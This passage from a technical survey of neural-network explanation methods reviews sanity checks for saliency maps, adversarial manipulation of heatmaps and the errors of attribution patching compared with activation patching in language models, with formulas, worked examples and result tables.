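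Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps depend on what the network has learned about the labels. They trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The gradient heatmaps again changed substantially. With gradient times input, many signs changed but the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

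### How the image shows through a random gradient

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. If a picture's background is 0, the background's scores are 0 whatever the gradient is, and only the object can receive relevance. To isolate this effect, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradients with two unrelated sets of random numbers and multiplied each set by the same photograph. The two products still resembled each other because the photograph dominated both.

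One can calculate the size of the effect for a simple picture in which a share p of the pixels has the value 1 and the rest have the value 0. If the two random gradients are independent and normally distributed around zero, the absolute scores have an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of

(2/π)·(1 − p) / (1 − (2/π)·p)

With p = 0.2, as in a thin digit on a black background, the absolute scores have a correlation of 0.58, although the gradients are unrelated. The signed scores have a correlation of 0.

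These zeros are correct because, in a network without biases, a pixel with the value 0 adds nothing to the output when zero is the reference, whether the network is trained or random. However, viewers can learn little about the network from the outline in such a heatmap. Much of the information about the weights is in the signs, which are lost if the heatmap shows only absolute values.

The architecture can also produce outlines in a plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3×3 filter over a picture, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In an area of uniform brightness, neighbouring units are all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels have the same derivative. At an edge, the derivative changes because the pattern of active units changes,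 so the edge appears in the heatmap even if the filter is random.

### The choice of images

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. Similar heatmaps for the two networks would then both be correct, and their similarity would not show that the method ignores the weights. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the heatmaps explain.

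They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to concentrate on something that a random network would not single out:

- In half of the digit pictures they deleted the bottom half, and the network had to recognise which pictures were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the addition and another had to name the digit, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy.
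- They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the one from a fixed group of five classes. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 per cent.

Guided backpropagation now did as well on the test as the plain gradient. On the tasks with two objects, both methods highlighted the object that determined the label, and their heatmaps clearly differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all. They did not test gradient times input.

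Their evidence consists of example heatmaps and is hard to reconcile with the BlockMNIST experiment by Shah and colleagues, where the gradient also highlighted the irrelevant block. Even so, the examples show that failure on ordinary photographs doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights everywhere. For ordinary photographs, though, the heatmaps still cannot show whether the network has learned anything.

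### Why noise passes the test

A method can also pass too easily. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two heatmaps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0 as long as C₂ is small compared with the variances. A method that produced fresh random noise for each network would therefore get a nearly perfect score. The gradients of deep networks can resemble noise (the shattered gradients described earlier), so the test does not show how much of the gradient's success comes from its dependence on the weights.

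Binder and colleagues compared the weight-randomization test with a removal test, in which they replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the removal test, but did worse than them on the randomization test. The group includes developers of LRP, and removal tests have their own weaknesses, but the reversed ranking shows that the two tests do not measure the same quality.

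Their other objection is that randomizing weights from the top layer down leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers φ keep their trained weights and the upper layers g are random, the network computes g(φ(x)). A pixel that doesn't affect φ(x) cannot affect the output, whatever the weights of g, so a correct heatmap should give it a score of zero before and after randomization. In an example with LRP, the surface of a lake and the grass around a golf hole stayed irrelevant after the upper layers became random.

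Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a bound for one neuron whose incoming weights are random with a mean of zero. The neuron receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 6 per cent of the time. In networks with skip connections, a signal can also bypass the random layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, its class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones.

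The heatmap that changes the most is therefore not necessarily the best. Binder and colleagues accept that random weights should affect an explanation, but recommend using the test only to decide whether a method passes, not to rank the methods that pass.

### A revised test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. One version starts scrambling the weights at the layer nearest the input, so that no trained feature detectors remain below random layers. It also averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, as SmoothGrad does, to remove some of the noise that had helped gradient methods.

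With this change, gradient methods produced noticeably more similar heatmaps before and after scrambling, so their scores got worse. Guided backpropagation and one of the LRP rules were hardly affected. These results support the suspicion that noise had improved the gradient's score. But the largest difference between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for a small part of that difference.

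The other version does without a similarity measure. It sorts the scores of a heatmap into bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase after all the weights have become random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

A positive value means the heatmap became more complex, which Hedström and colleagues expect from a method that depends on the weights. This measure avoids the advantage that SSIM gives to unrelated heatmaps, but a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If the same relevance scores moved from a dog to the lawn, the value would be 0.

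### Moving a digit across the picture

When a test alters the input instead of the weights, a small change in the heatmap is usually a good result. The continuity measure of Montavon and colleagues, illustrated earlier with max(x₁, x₂), is only the worst case over all pairs of inputs. This value is usually infinite for sensitivity analysis of a ReLU network, so it cannot show which of two such networks has the steadier heatmaps.

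Tracking the scores as the input changes gradually is more informative. Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten 2 from left to right across the input of a convolutional network. At each position they recorded the network's output for the class "2" and added up the relevance in each quarter of the picture. Relevance should move from the left quarters to the right ones along with the digit, so some change is correct. The output varied relatively little, but the scores from sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition fluctuated strongly. The scores from deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues had helped develop, changed fairly smoothly.

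A method that gives the same heatmap for every input is useless, yet it has perfect continuity. Pure noise likewise does extremely well on tests that randomize the weights. Passing one of these tests therefore means more if the method also passes the other.

### Changing the heatmap on purpose

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani and Abid (2017) searched for the small image changes that affect the heatmap most. Using photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they found altered images that looked almost the same as the originals and that the network assigned to the same class, but whose heatmaps were very different. The attacks worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. One example, reproduced in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), limits the change to 8 brightness levels per pixel, about 3 per cent of the usual range of 0 to 255.

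An ordinary adversarial attack pushes an image across the boundary between two classes. An attack on the explanation moves it along the boundary instead, so the class stays the same. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise ‖R(x + δ) − R(x)‖, where δ is small and the predicted class stays the same

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, showed that an attacker can steer the heatmap towards a chosen pattern while barely changing the network's output. A company could in principle use this to hide a model's reliance on a forbidden feature. Unlike the constant shift that Kindermans and colleagues applied to the inputs, these attacks do not alter the network or change what an input value of zero means.

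### Curvature

A gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant. Where this surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. Take the distance from the origin, f(x) = ‖x‖:

| Input | Output | Sensitivity analysis | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) |

The inputs are only 0.14 apart and have the same output, but all the relevance has moved from one feature to the other. At a distance of 10 from the origin, where the circle of constant output is much flatter, a step of the same length turns the gradient by less than one degree.

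For smooth functions in general, the Hessian matrix H, which contains the second derivatives, describes this effect:

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + H·δ

Suppose an attacker takes a step of length ε at right angles to the gradient, in a direction where the Hessian H multiplies the step by λ. The gradient then changes by about λ·ε, but the output changes by only about ½·λ·ε². With λ = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the gradient changes by 10 and the output by 0.05. Ghorbani and Abid also used the Hessian to explain why explanations are fragile.

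An attacker can move an image a long way in input space without visibly changing it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If each value changes by 3 per cent of its range, no pixel looks noticeably different, but the Euclidean length of the whole step is about 12 times the range of a single value.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives with respect to the input are zero almost everywhere. An attacker who wants to use second derivatives can search for an altered image with a smooth approximation of the network, then test that image on the original network.

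### Smoother activations and averaging

The analysis also suggests a remedy. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function called softplus when computing the heatmap, and reported that this made manipulation harder:

softplus(u) = (1/β)·ln(1 + exp(β·u))

With a large β, softplus is almost identical to ReLU, while a small β spreads the kink over a wider range. The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4, so a smaller β limits the curvature that each unit can add.

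In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the sensitivity scores are (4, 1) at (1, 1.01) and (9, 0) at (1, 0.99). Replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 1 removes this jump, giving scores of about (5.8, 0.2) at both points. But it also changes the output at (1, 1.01) from 3.01 to 3.75, so the steadier heatmap explains a different function. The difference between the two functions can grow over many layers. A larger β reduces this error but brings back some of the instability.

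For a single unit, the slope of softplus equals the average slope of a ReLU whose weighted sum has noise from a logistic distribution added to it. Smoothing the activation is therefore closely related to SmoothGrad, but it needs only one backward pass instead of one for every noisy copy. Montavon and colleagues also describe an averaging method for LRP that shifts the image by a few pixels in various directions, moves the resulting heatmaps back and averages them.

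Averaging gradients does not guarantee protection from manipulation, since Ghorbani and Abid could still manipulate integrated gradients. Developers can also train the network to be less sensitive to small changes in the input, but Shah and colleagues' robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images.

### Is the method at fault, or the model?

An unstable heatmap may come from a faulty explanation method, or it may correctly show that the network's local behaviour changes quickly. The attacks by themselves fit the second reading, because the gradient of an altered image is the true gradient at that point, and a tiny change to the newly highlighted pixels would have the largest effect on the output. The adversarially trained networks on BlockMNIST indirectly support this reading, because their heatmaps improved with the same explanation method.

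The test with the moving digit is better evidence against the method. Every method explained the same network on the same pictures, but only some of the explanations fluctuated strongly. If an explanation is meant to divide the output among the parts of the picture, large jumps are hard to justify when the output hardly varies. The smoother scores are not necessarily right, but they show that the fluctuation was avoidable.

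One can often separate the two readings by changing a feature at both inputs and measuring the effect. In the example f(x) = ‖x‖, raising x₁ has these effects:

| Increase in x₁ | Rise in output at (0.1, 0) | Rise in output at (0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.905 |

The small step changes the output differently for the two inputs, as the gradients predict. The large step changes it almost equally for both, and anyone who relied on the gradients would wrongly expect x₁ to have no effect at (0, 0.1). Either reading of the function can therefore be right, depending on the size of the change.

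For photographs, gradients may become unreliable after quite small changes to the input, as the 10 per cent changes to single pixels by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest. A claim that a heatmap is stable or unstable should therefore name the method, as *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* calls for, and state the size of the input change whose effect the heatmap is meant to predict.

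## Neurons and attention heads in language models: gradient estimates against exact interventions

The size of a change also matters for changes inside the network. In a language model, researchers can replace the activation of one neuron or attention head, rerun the later layers and measure exactly how the output changes. They can then compare the result with the gradient estimate, without planting a known answer, retraining the model or judging how a heatmap should look.

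### Gradient times activation

Let a be the activation of one neuron, and let f(a) be the output when a takes a given value, with the input fixed and all later layers recomputed. For a replacement value a′, the first-order Taylor expansion around the actual activation gives

f(a′) − f(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

Setting the neuron to zero (a′ = 0) changes the output by about −a·∂f/∂a. Gradient times activation, a·∂f/∂a, therefore estimates how much the output would fall without the neuron. An attention head produces a vector, so its estimate is the sum of these products over all the vector's entries, as for a word's embedding.

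In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the hidden activations at (1, 4) are 6 and 0, and the output's derivative with respect to each is 1. Gradient times activation therefore gives 6 and 0, so the second neuron seems unimportant. At (4, 1), the activations are 9 and 3. Replacing either neuron's activation at (1, 4) with its value at (4, 1) raises the output by 3. The gradient times the change in activation predicts this exactly, because the hidden activations are simply added to give the output. The second neuron's score depends on whether its activation is replaced with zero or with its value at another input.

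The product also avoids the scaling problem that sensitivity scores have for hidden neurons. Rescaling a neuron by c multiplies a′ − a by c and divides the derivative by c, so the estimate stays the same.

### Pruning scores

Developers who want a smaller network need to know which parts they can delete. Molchanov and colleagues used gradient times activation to choose parts of convolutional networks for deletion, and Michel and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to the attention heads of transformers. For a training loss L, the score is

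average of |a · ∂L/∂a| over many inputs

The absolute value keeps opposite effects from cancelling, as squaring does in sensitivity maps. Mørch and colleagues had estimated the effect of removing voxels from brain scans in a similar way. Such averages don't explain individual decisions. But *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) groups Michel and colleagues' score with newer methods that use gradients to estimate the contributions of many parts at once.

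### Activation patching and attribution patching

Zero can be an unusual value for an attention head. Activation patching instead takes the replacement from a second prompt:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one relevant respect.
2. Run the model on both and store the activations.
3. Run the model on one prompt again, but give one component its activation from the other prompt.
4. Measure the change in the output, for example in the difference between the logits of two answers.

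A common task is indirect object identification. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Swapping the names changes the right answer, and patching shows which heads are responsible.

Every component needs its own rerun. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons in its feed-forward (MLP) layers. Neel Nanda (2023) therefore proposed attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together. If M is the output measure and δ = a′ − a is the change in a component's activation, the estimate is

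Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

This requires two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, the connections that carry one component's output into a later one. They ranked the edges by absolute score and kept the top k as a circuit, the part of the network that carries out the task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds with one graphics card. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Hanna and colleagues later extended the edge method with integrated gradients to obtain more faithful circuits.

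The estimate fails if the output measure is the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after patching. This divergence is at its minimum when nothing is patched, so its gradient there is zero and every component gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using measures such as logit differences.

Activation patching gives an exact effect only for the chosen intervention, and a different contrasting prompt or output measure can change the result. Partial patches can also create states that neither prompt would produce. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched the states at two word positions in Pythia-410M, an open research model, one layer at a time. In two of the layers, the resulting change in output was about 120 per cent of the change from switching the entire prompt. Activation patching is therefore a reliable way to check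 gradient estimates, but it does not establish a component's function.

### The error of a first-order estimate

If the output measure is smooth, the true effect Δ differs from the estimate by

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian of the output measure with respect to the patched activation, and Φ is the remainder. Zhang and Wang bound the remainder by L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ limits how fast the Hessian changes between the old and new activations. They propose adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. A program can compute it with a second backward pass, without writing out the whole Hessian. They also define a reliability score,

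R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

which compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate. A value near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

A small example shows when the correction works. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and a is the difference between their logits. The log-probability of the first answer is M(a) = −ln(1 + e^(−a)). Changing a has these effects:

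| Change in a | True effect | First-order estimate | With second-order term | R̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.380 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.693 | 4.000 | −4.000 | 2 |
| 8 to 0 | −0.693 | −0.003 | −0.013 | 4 |

For the small change, the correction removes nearly all the error. For the change from 0 to 8, it overshoots and reverses the sign of the estimate. For the change from 8 to 0, the starting point is so saturated that neither the gradient nor the Hessian helps predict what happens near 0. The reliability score correctly flags both large changes, but it can't improve the estimates.

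Zhang and Wang therefore also split the change into K equal steps and compute a new gradient and second-order term at each. Under their smoothness assumption, the bound on the error shrinks by a factor of K². In the example, five steps give 0.59 for the change from 0 to 8 and −0.59 for the change from 8 to 0.

### How large the errors are in practice

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with activation patching in 14 combinations of model and task. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were indirect object identification, factual sentence completion, and Greater-Than, where the model must continue a sentence about a war with an end year later than the start year. They measured the log-probability of the correct next token. For the factual and Greater-Than tasks, the contrasting prompt had a random token in one position.

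They took the five heads with the largest true effects and divided the average absolute error of their estimates by the range of the true effects. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4 | 0.6 | not reported |
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
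| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The error of attribution patching ranged from 7.4 to 68.7 per cent. The lowest figure is doubtful because, as Zhang and Wang note, Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit number that the task needs as a single token. Without it, the lowest error is 14.8 per cent. Errors were largest on the factual sentences, at 42 to 69 per cent across all five models.

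The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, where the error more than doubled, from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to activation changes too large for a single expansion, as in the change from 0 to 8 above. Using five steps instead of one reduced the error to 18.0 per cent.

In their tests with integrated gradients, they moved one head at a time from its old activation to its new one and averaged the gradient along the way. With enough steps, this must converge to the exact effect of patching that head. But in the difficult Pythia case, the reported error was 17.3 per cent with 10 steps and 18.5 per cent with 35. Too few steps can't explain an error that stays this large, so part of it may come from numerical precision or from a mismatch in what the two procedures measured.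 The same may be true of the large errors on the factual sentences, where integrated gradients with 10 steps also did little better than attribution patching.

### Finding the important heads

A researcher who only wants a short list of heads can tolerate errors that don't change the ranking. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects. This is strong evidence for the method, since the model has 144 heads and the method needed only one backward pass per prompt.

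The missing head was head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11). It ranked 7th by its true effect, 0.765, but 27th by its estimated effect, 0.174. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. A researcher who didn't know the true effect could have seen from the reliability score of 1.32 that the estimate was suspect. L4H11 is part of the known circuit for this task, but a circuit built from the 20 highest first-order estimates would leave it out.

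Other tasks were less favourable:

- On Greater-Than in the same model, attribution patching found 70 per cent of the top five heads but only 49 per cent of the top 20. The five-step correction raised these figures to 83 and 54 per cent.
- On factual sentences, it found 31 per cent of the top five heads in Pythia-410M, 47 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 46 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

A high rate of recovery on one well-studied task therefore doesn't carry over to others, even in the same model.

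The reliability score also missed some large errors and raised many false alarms. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 89 per cent of the measurements with a relative error above 50 per cent, but only 36 per cent of the flagged measurements had an error that large.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from curvature at the patched component. The architecture supports this for attention heads, because Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which enters the following layers through a linear map. Any curvature must therefore come from later operations, such as normalisation, attention and the activation functions of MLP neurons.

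For neurons, the evidence is less clear. Let z be the weighted sum that a neuron receives and h = GeLU(z) its activation, where GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. By the chain rule, the curvature of the output with respect to z is

d²M/dz² = M″(h) · GeLU′(z)² + M′(h) · GeLU″(z)

The term with M″(h) contains the response of the later network, and the term with GeLU″(z) contains the neuron's own curvature. Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as GeLU″(z) and almost uncorrelated with it. When they corrected the estimate with ½·GeLU″(z)·δ², the errors were above 750 per cent. Some of this failure could be due to the formula omitting the factor M′(h), which converts a change in the neuron's activation into a change in the output and can have either sign.

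Another of their results suggests that the neuron's own curvature matters a great deal. They applied attribution patching both before and after the activation function. In both cases, the patched neuron sends the same value to the rest of the network, so the true effect is the same. The median errors were very different:

| Model | Before the activation function | Before, with one-step correction | After the activation function |
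|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 6.2% |

When applied after the activation function, the estimate uses the neuron's actual change in activation, GeLU(z′) − GeLU(z), instead of predicting it from the slope at z. The layers after the neuron are the same in both cases, so most of the error in the estimate applied before the activation function must come from the function itself. For MLP neurons, measuring the change after the activation function takes no extra computation and worked better than the second-order correction.

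Layer normalisation was another suspected source of error, since it makes the response depend on the length of a token's vector. Suppose a normalising step turns the vector (2, 0) into (1, 0). The step's derivative along the first coordinate is zero, because stretching the vector doesn't change its direction. The gradient estimate for a patch that replaces (2, 0) with (−2, 0) would therefore be zero, although the patch reverses the normalised vector.

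Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this explanation by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number in one normalisation step at a time, briefly retraining the model after each replacement. The models kept most of their ability to predict text. Baroni and colleagues then compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 Small on 480 indirect-object prompts, patching the whole state of a token before each layer, where attribution patching's estimate was known to be poor.

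Removing layer normalisation did not reduce the error, which was on average 0.026 higher per layer than in a model given the same extra training with normalisation kept (standard deviation between layers 0.082). Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit the method. The result comes from one small model and one task, and retraining may also have changed the rest of the network, but it makes normalisation an unlikely main cause in this case. Removing normalisation did eliminate the error of a simpler method that estimates only a head's direct contribution to the logits, an error that was about 49 per cent of the average effect in the original model.

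### A close fit near the output

First-order estimates should be most accurate where few nonlinear operations remain before the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested them on the readout, the last layer's state at the final token. This state passes through only a final normalisation and the step that produces the logits. Replacing the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire prompt, so two ordinary runs of the model give the exact effect.

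The median difference between the first-order estimate and the true effect ranged from 0.05 to 3.8 per cent across thirteen models. Tanyel and Ayvaz excluded a fourteenth, Gemma-2-9B, because the estimate was less accurate for it. That model limits the size of its logits with a tanh function, and removing this limit eliminated most of the difference from the other model families.

They usually took the gradient halfway between the old and new states, unlike standard attribution patching. In the log-probability example, the halfway gradient for the change from 0 to 1 gives 0.378, compared with a true effect of 0.380 and a standard estimate of 0.500. Tanyel and Ayvaz also used gradients at the starting point. When their data contained every pair of prompts in both directions, averaging these gradients gave the mean of the slopes at the two ends. This is the trapezoidal rule, and its error is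 normally about twice that of the halfway gradient (the midpoint rule), with the opposite sign. The measured errors fit this pattern closely, with opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases and a median ratio of midpoint to trapezoidal error of −0.52.

The close fit confirms the Taylor approximation where the remaining computation is nearly linear, but at this location a researcher doesn't need an estimate. Deeper inside the network, the first-order theory was less successful. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied methods that learn a direction within a state and copy only the part of the state that lies along it. To first order, if w is the gradient and d a direction of length 1, copying this part changes the output by

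(w·d)(d·δ)

For perpendicular directions that together span the state, these effects add up to w·δ, the estimate for the whole state, but the effect along one direction can exceed that total. With δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the original coordinates get scores of 1 and 0, while directions rotated by 22.5 degrees get 1.207 and −0.207. Conservation again does not determine how much each part receives, here because the scores depend on the choice of directions.

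Inside the network, the theory's predictions of how much a learned direction's effect would exceed the whole state's had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the measured excess. At 4,894 locations, at least one learned direction had a larger effect than the theory's maximum, mostly because the patch changed the attention weights.

### Other rules for the backward pass

Researchers have tried to improve attribution patching without measuring each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching outperformed all the other fast alternatives to activation patching they tested. They also identified two kinds of failure that produce false negatives, where important components get low scores. Zhang and Wang describe these failures as a mismatch between activation regions and as cancellation.

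The change from 8 to 0 in the log-probability example illustrates a mismatch between the flat region where the gradient is taken and the steep region where the patched activation lies. Cancellation can occur when a head affects the output along two routes. If the estimated effects are +2 and −1.9, the head scores only 0.1. But if the negative effect is really −1 because a later layer saturates, the true total is 1, so a moderate error on one route makes the estimated total ten times too small.

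Kramár and colleagues changed the calculation to address both failures and provided a way to bound the probability that false negatives remain. They report a significant further improvement. In a small comparison on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's implementation of this variant reduced the median error from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent for attention heads, but only from 35.2 to 33.8 per cent for neurons before the activation function.

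GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes how the gradient passes through softmax and normalisation. In the same comparison, it reduced the median error for heads to 2.6 per cent, but its estimates for the five most important heads were significantly worse than those of ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed in 2025, multiplies the difference between the two activations by coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, where attribution patching uses the gradient. Zhang and Wang credit it with more faithful circuits, but they left it out of their main comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. Their results therefore do not show whether RelP estimates the effects of single heads more accurately. A rule that divides the output sensibly may not predict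 the effect of a patch, as with the detached attention weights in Ali and colleagues' method.

### When to measure instead of estimate

Activation patching is a better choice than second-order correction for a researcher who doubts the gradient estimates for only a few heads. For a single head, patching takes one additional forward pass and has no approximation error, while the one-step correction takes two backward passes and the five-step version takes ten.

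The one-step correction becomes attractive if one calculation can serve all heads together, and Zhang and Wang describe such a calculation. However, multiplying the Hessian by the changes of all heads at once gives head i the term

½ Σ_j δ_iᵀH_ij δ_j

This includes head i's interactions with every other head j, whereas patching head i alone involves only H_ii. The version that needs less compute therefore estimates a slightly different quantity.

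Zhang and Wang also propose correcting only the components with a high reliability score. But the score already contains the second-order term, so anyone who has calculated it for every head can correct them all by addition. Selecting heads saves work only if the next step needs more computation, such as a correction in several steps or an exact measurement.

A follow-up in October 2026 uses exact measurements to correct the estimates that remain. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Their method has these steps:

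1. Divide the components into groups by the size of their estimates.
2. Measure a few components from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error of this sample.
4. Add it to the estimates of all unmeasured components.
5. Use the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates.

Suppose the true effects of three sampled neurons exceed their estimates by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The method then raises the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the median, 0.2, so that one very large error does not distort the correction.

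Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a demanding baseline, which used the same computing time entirely for exact measurements of the highest-scoring components. For the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, their method had 17 to 26 per cent less error than the baseline across three tasks.

The estimation errors for a given component also recur from one prompt to the next. By learning these errors from earlier prompts, the team reduced the error in average effects on factual sentences by 75 to 79 per cent, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. The earlier measurements also take time, but the team projects that the method will save at least that much time within a few thousand prompts. The largest gains are therefore in estimating a component's average role in a task rather than in explaining a single output.

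### From single components to circuits

A circuit chosen using perfect scores for single components can still be poor. If either of two heads is enough for a task, both correctly score zero, like the two redundant features in the earlier example, but a circuit that omits both will fail. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates of individual effects do not imply that a circuit is faithful when many components change together. Zhang and Wang also acknowledge that their correction does not show whether a circuit is complete or contains unnecessary parts.

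The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues (2025), tests whole circuits. It covers 12 combinations of task and model, using GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each attribution method, the benchmark keeps the k components with the highest scores and gives all the others their activations from a contrasting prompt. If m_k is the resulting logit difference, faithfulness is

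(m_k − m_0) / (m_all − m_0)

where m_0 is the logit difference with every component replaced and m_all the difference in the intact model. The main score, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

Arora and colleagues compared their learned scores with gradient times the activation difference, integrated gradients and several other methods. On the public test set, their scores were significantly better than all of these, both for whole components and for edges. On the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, their edge scores had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Ranking components by gradients therefore leaves much room for improvement on this benchmark.

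A higher CPR doesn't always mean a better reproduction of the model, though. A circuit that matched the intact model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. An average of 5.6 means the selected components push the output much further towards the right answer than the intact model does. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for having no upper limit and for giving too much weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking gains about 0.25 because the circuit eventually includes every component.

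Another measure in the benchmark, CMD, records how far the circuit's faithfulness deviates from 1, so lower values are better. Zhang and Wang used both measures to test edges on indirect object identification:

| Model | Measure | Attribution patching | With integrated gradients | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | CPR | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 |
| GPT-2 Small | CMD | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
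| Qwen2.5-0.5B | CPR | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | CMD | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CPR | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CMD | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

Integrated gradients here move all the components along the path together, so the scores include interactions that patching one edge at a time would exclude. The five-step correction beat both other methods on both measures in five of the six settings Zhang and Wang tested, which also included multiple-choice questions. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on indirect object identification. In that setting, the correction had reduced the error for the five most important heads from 16.5 to 6.6 per cent, but when Zhang and Wang applied it to edges, the resulting circuits deviated more from the intact model than the circuits from the uncorrected gradient did.

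## Studies with users and audits in medical imaging

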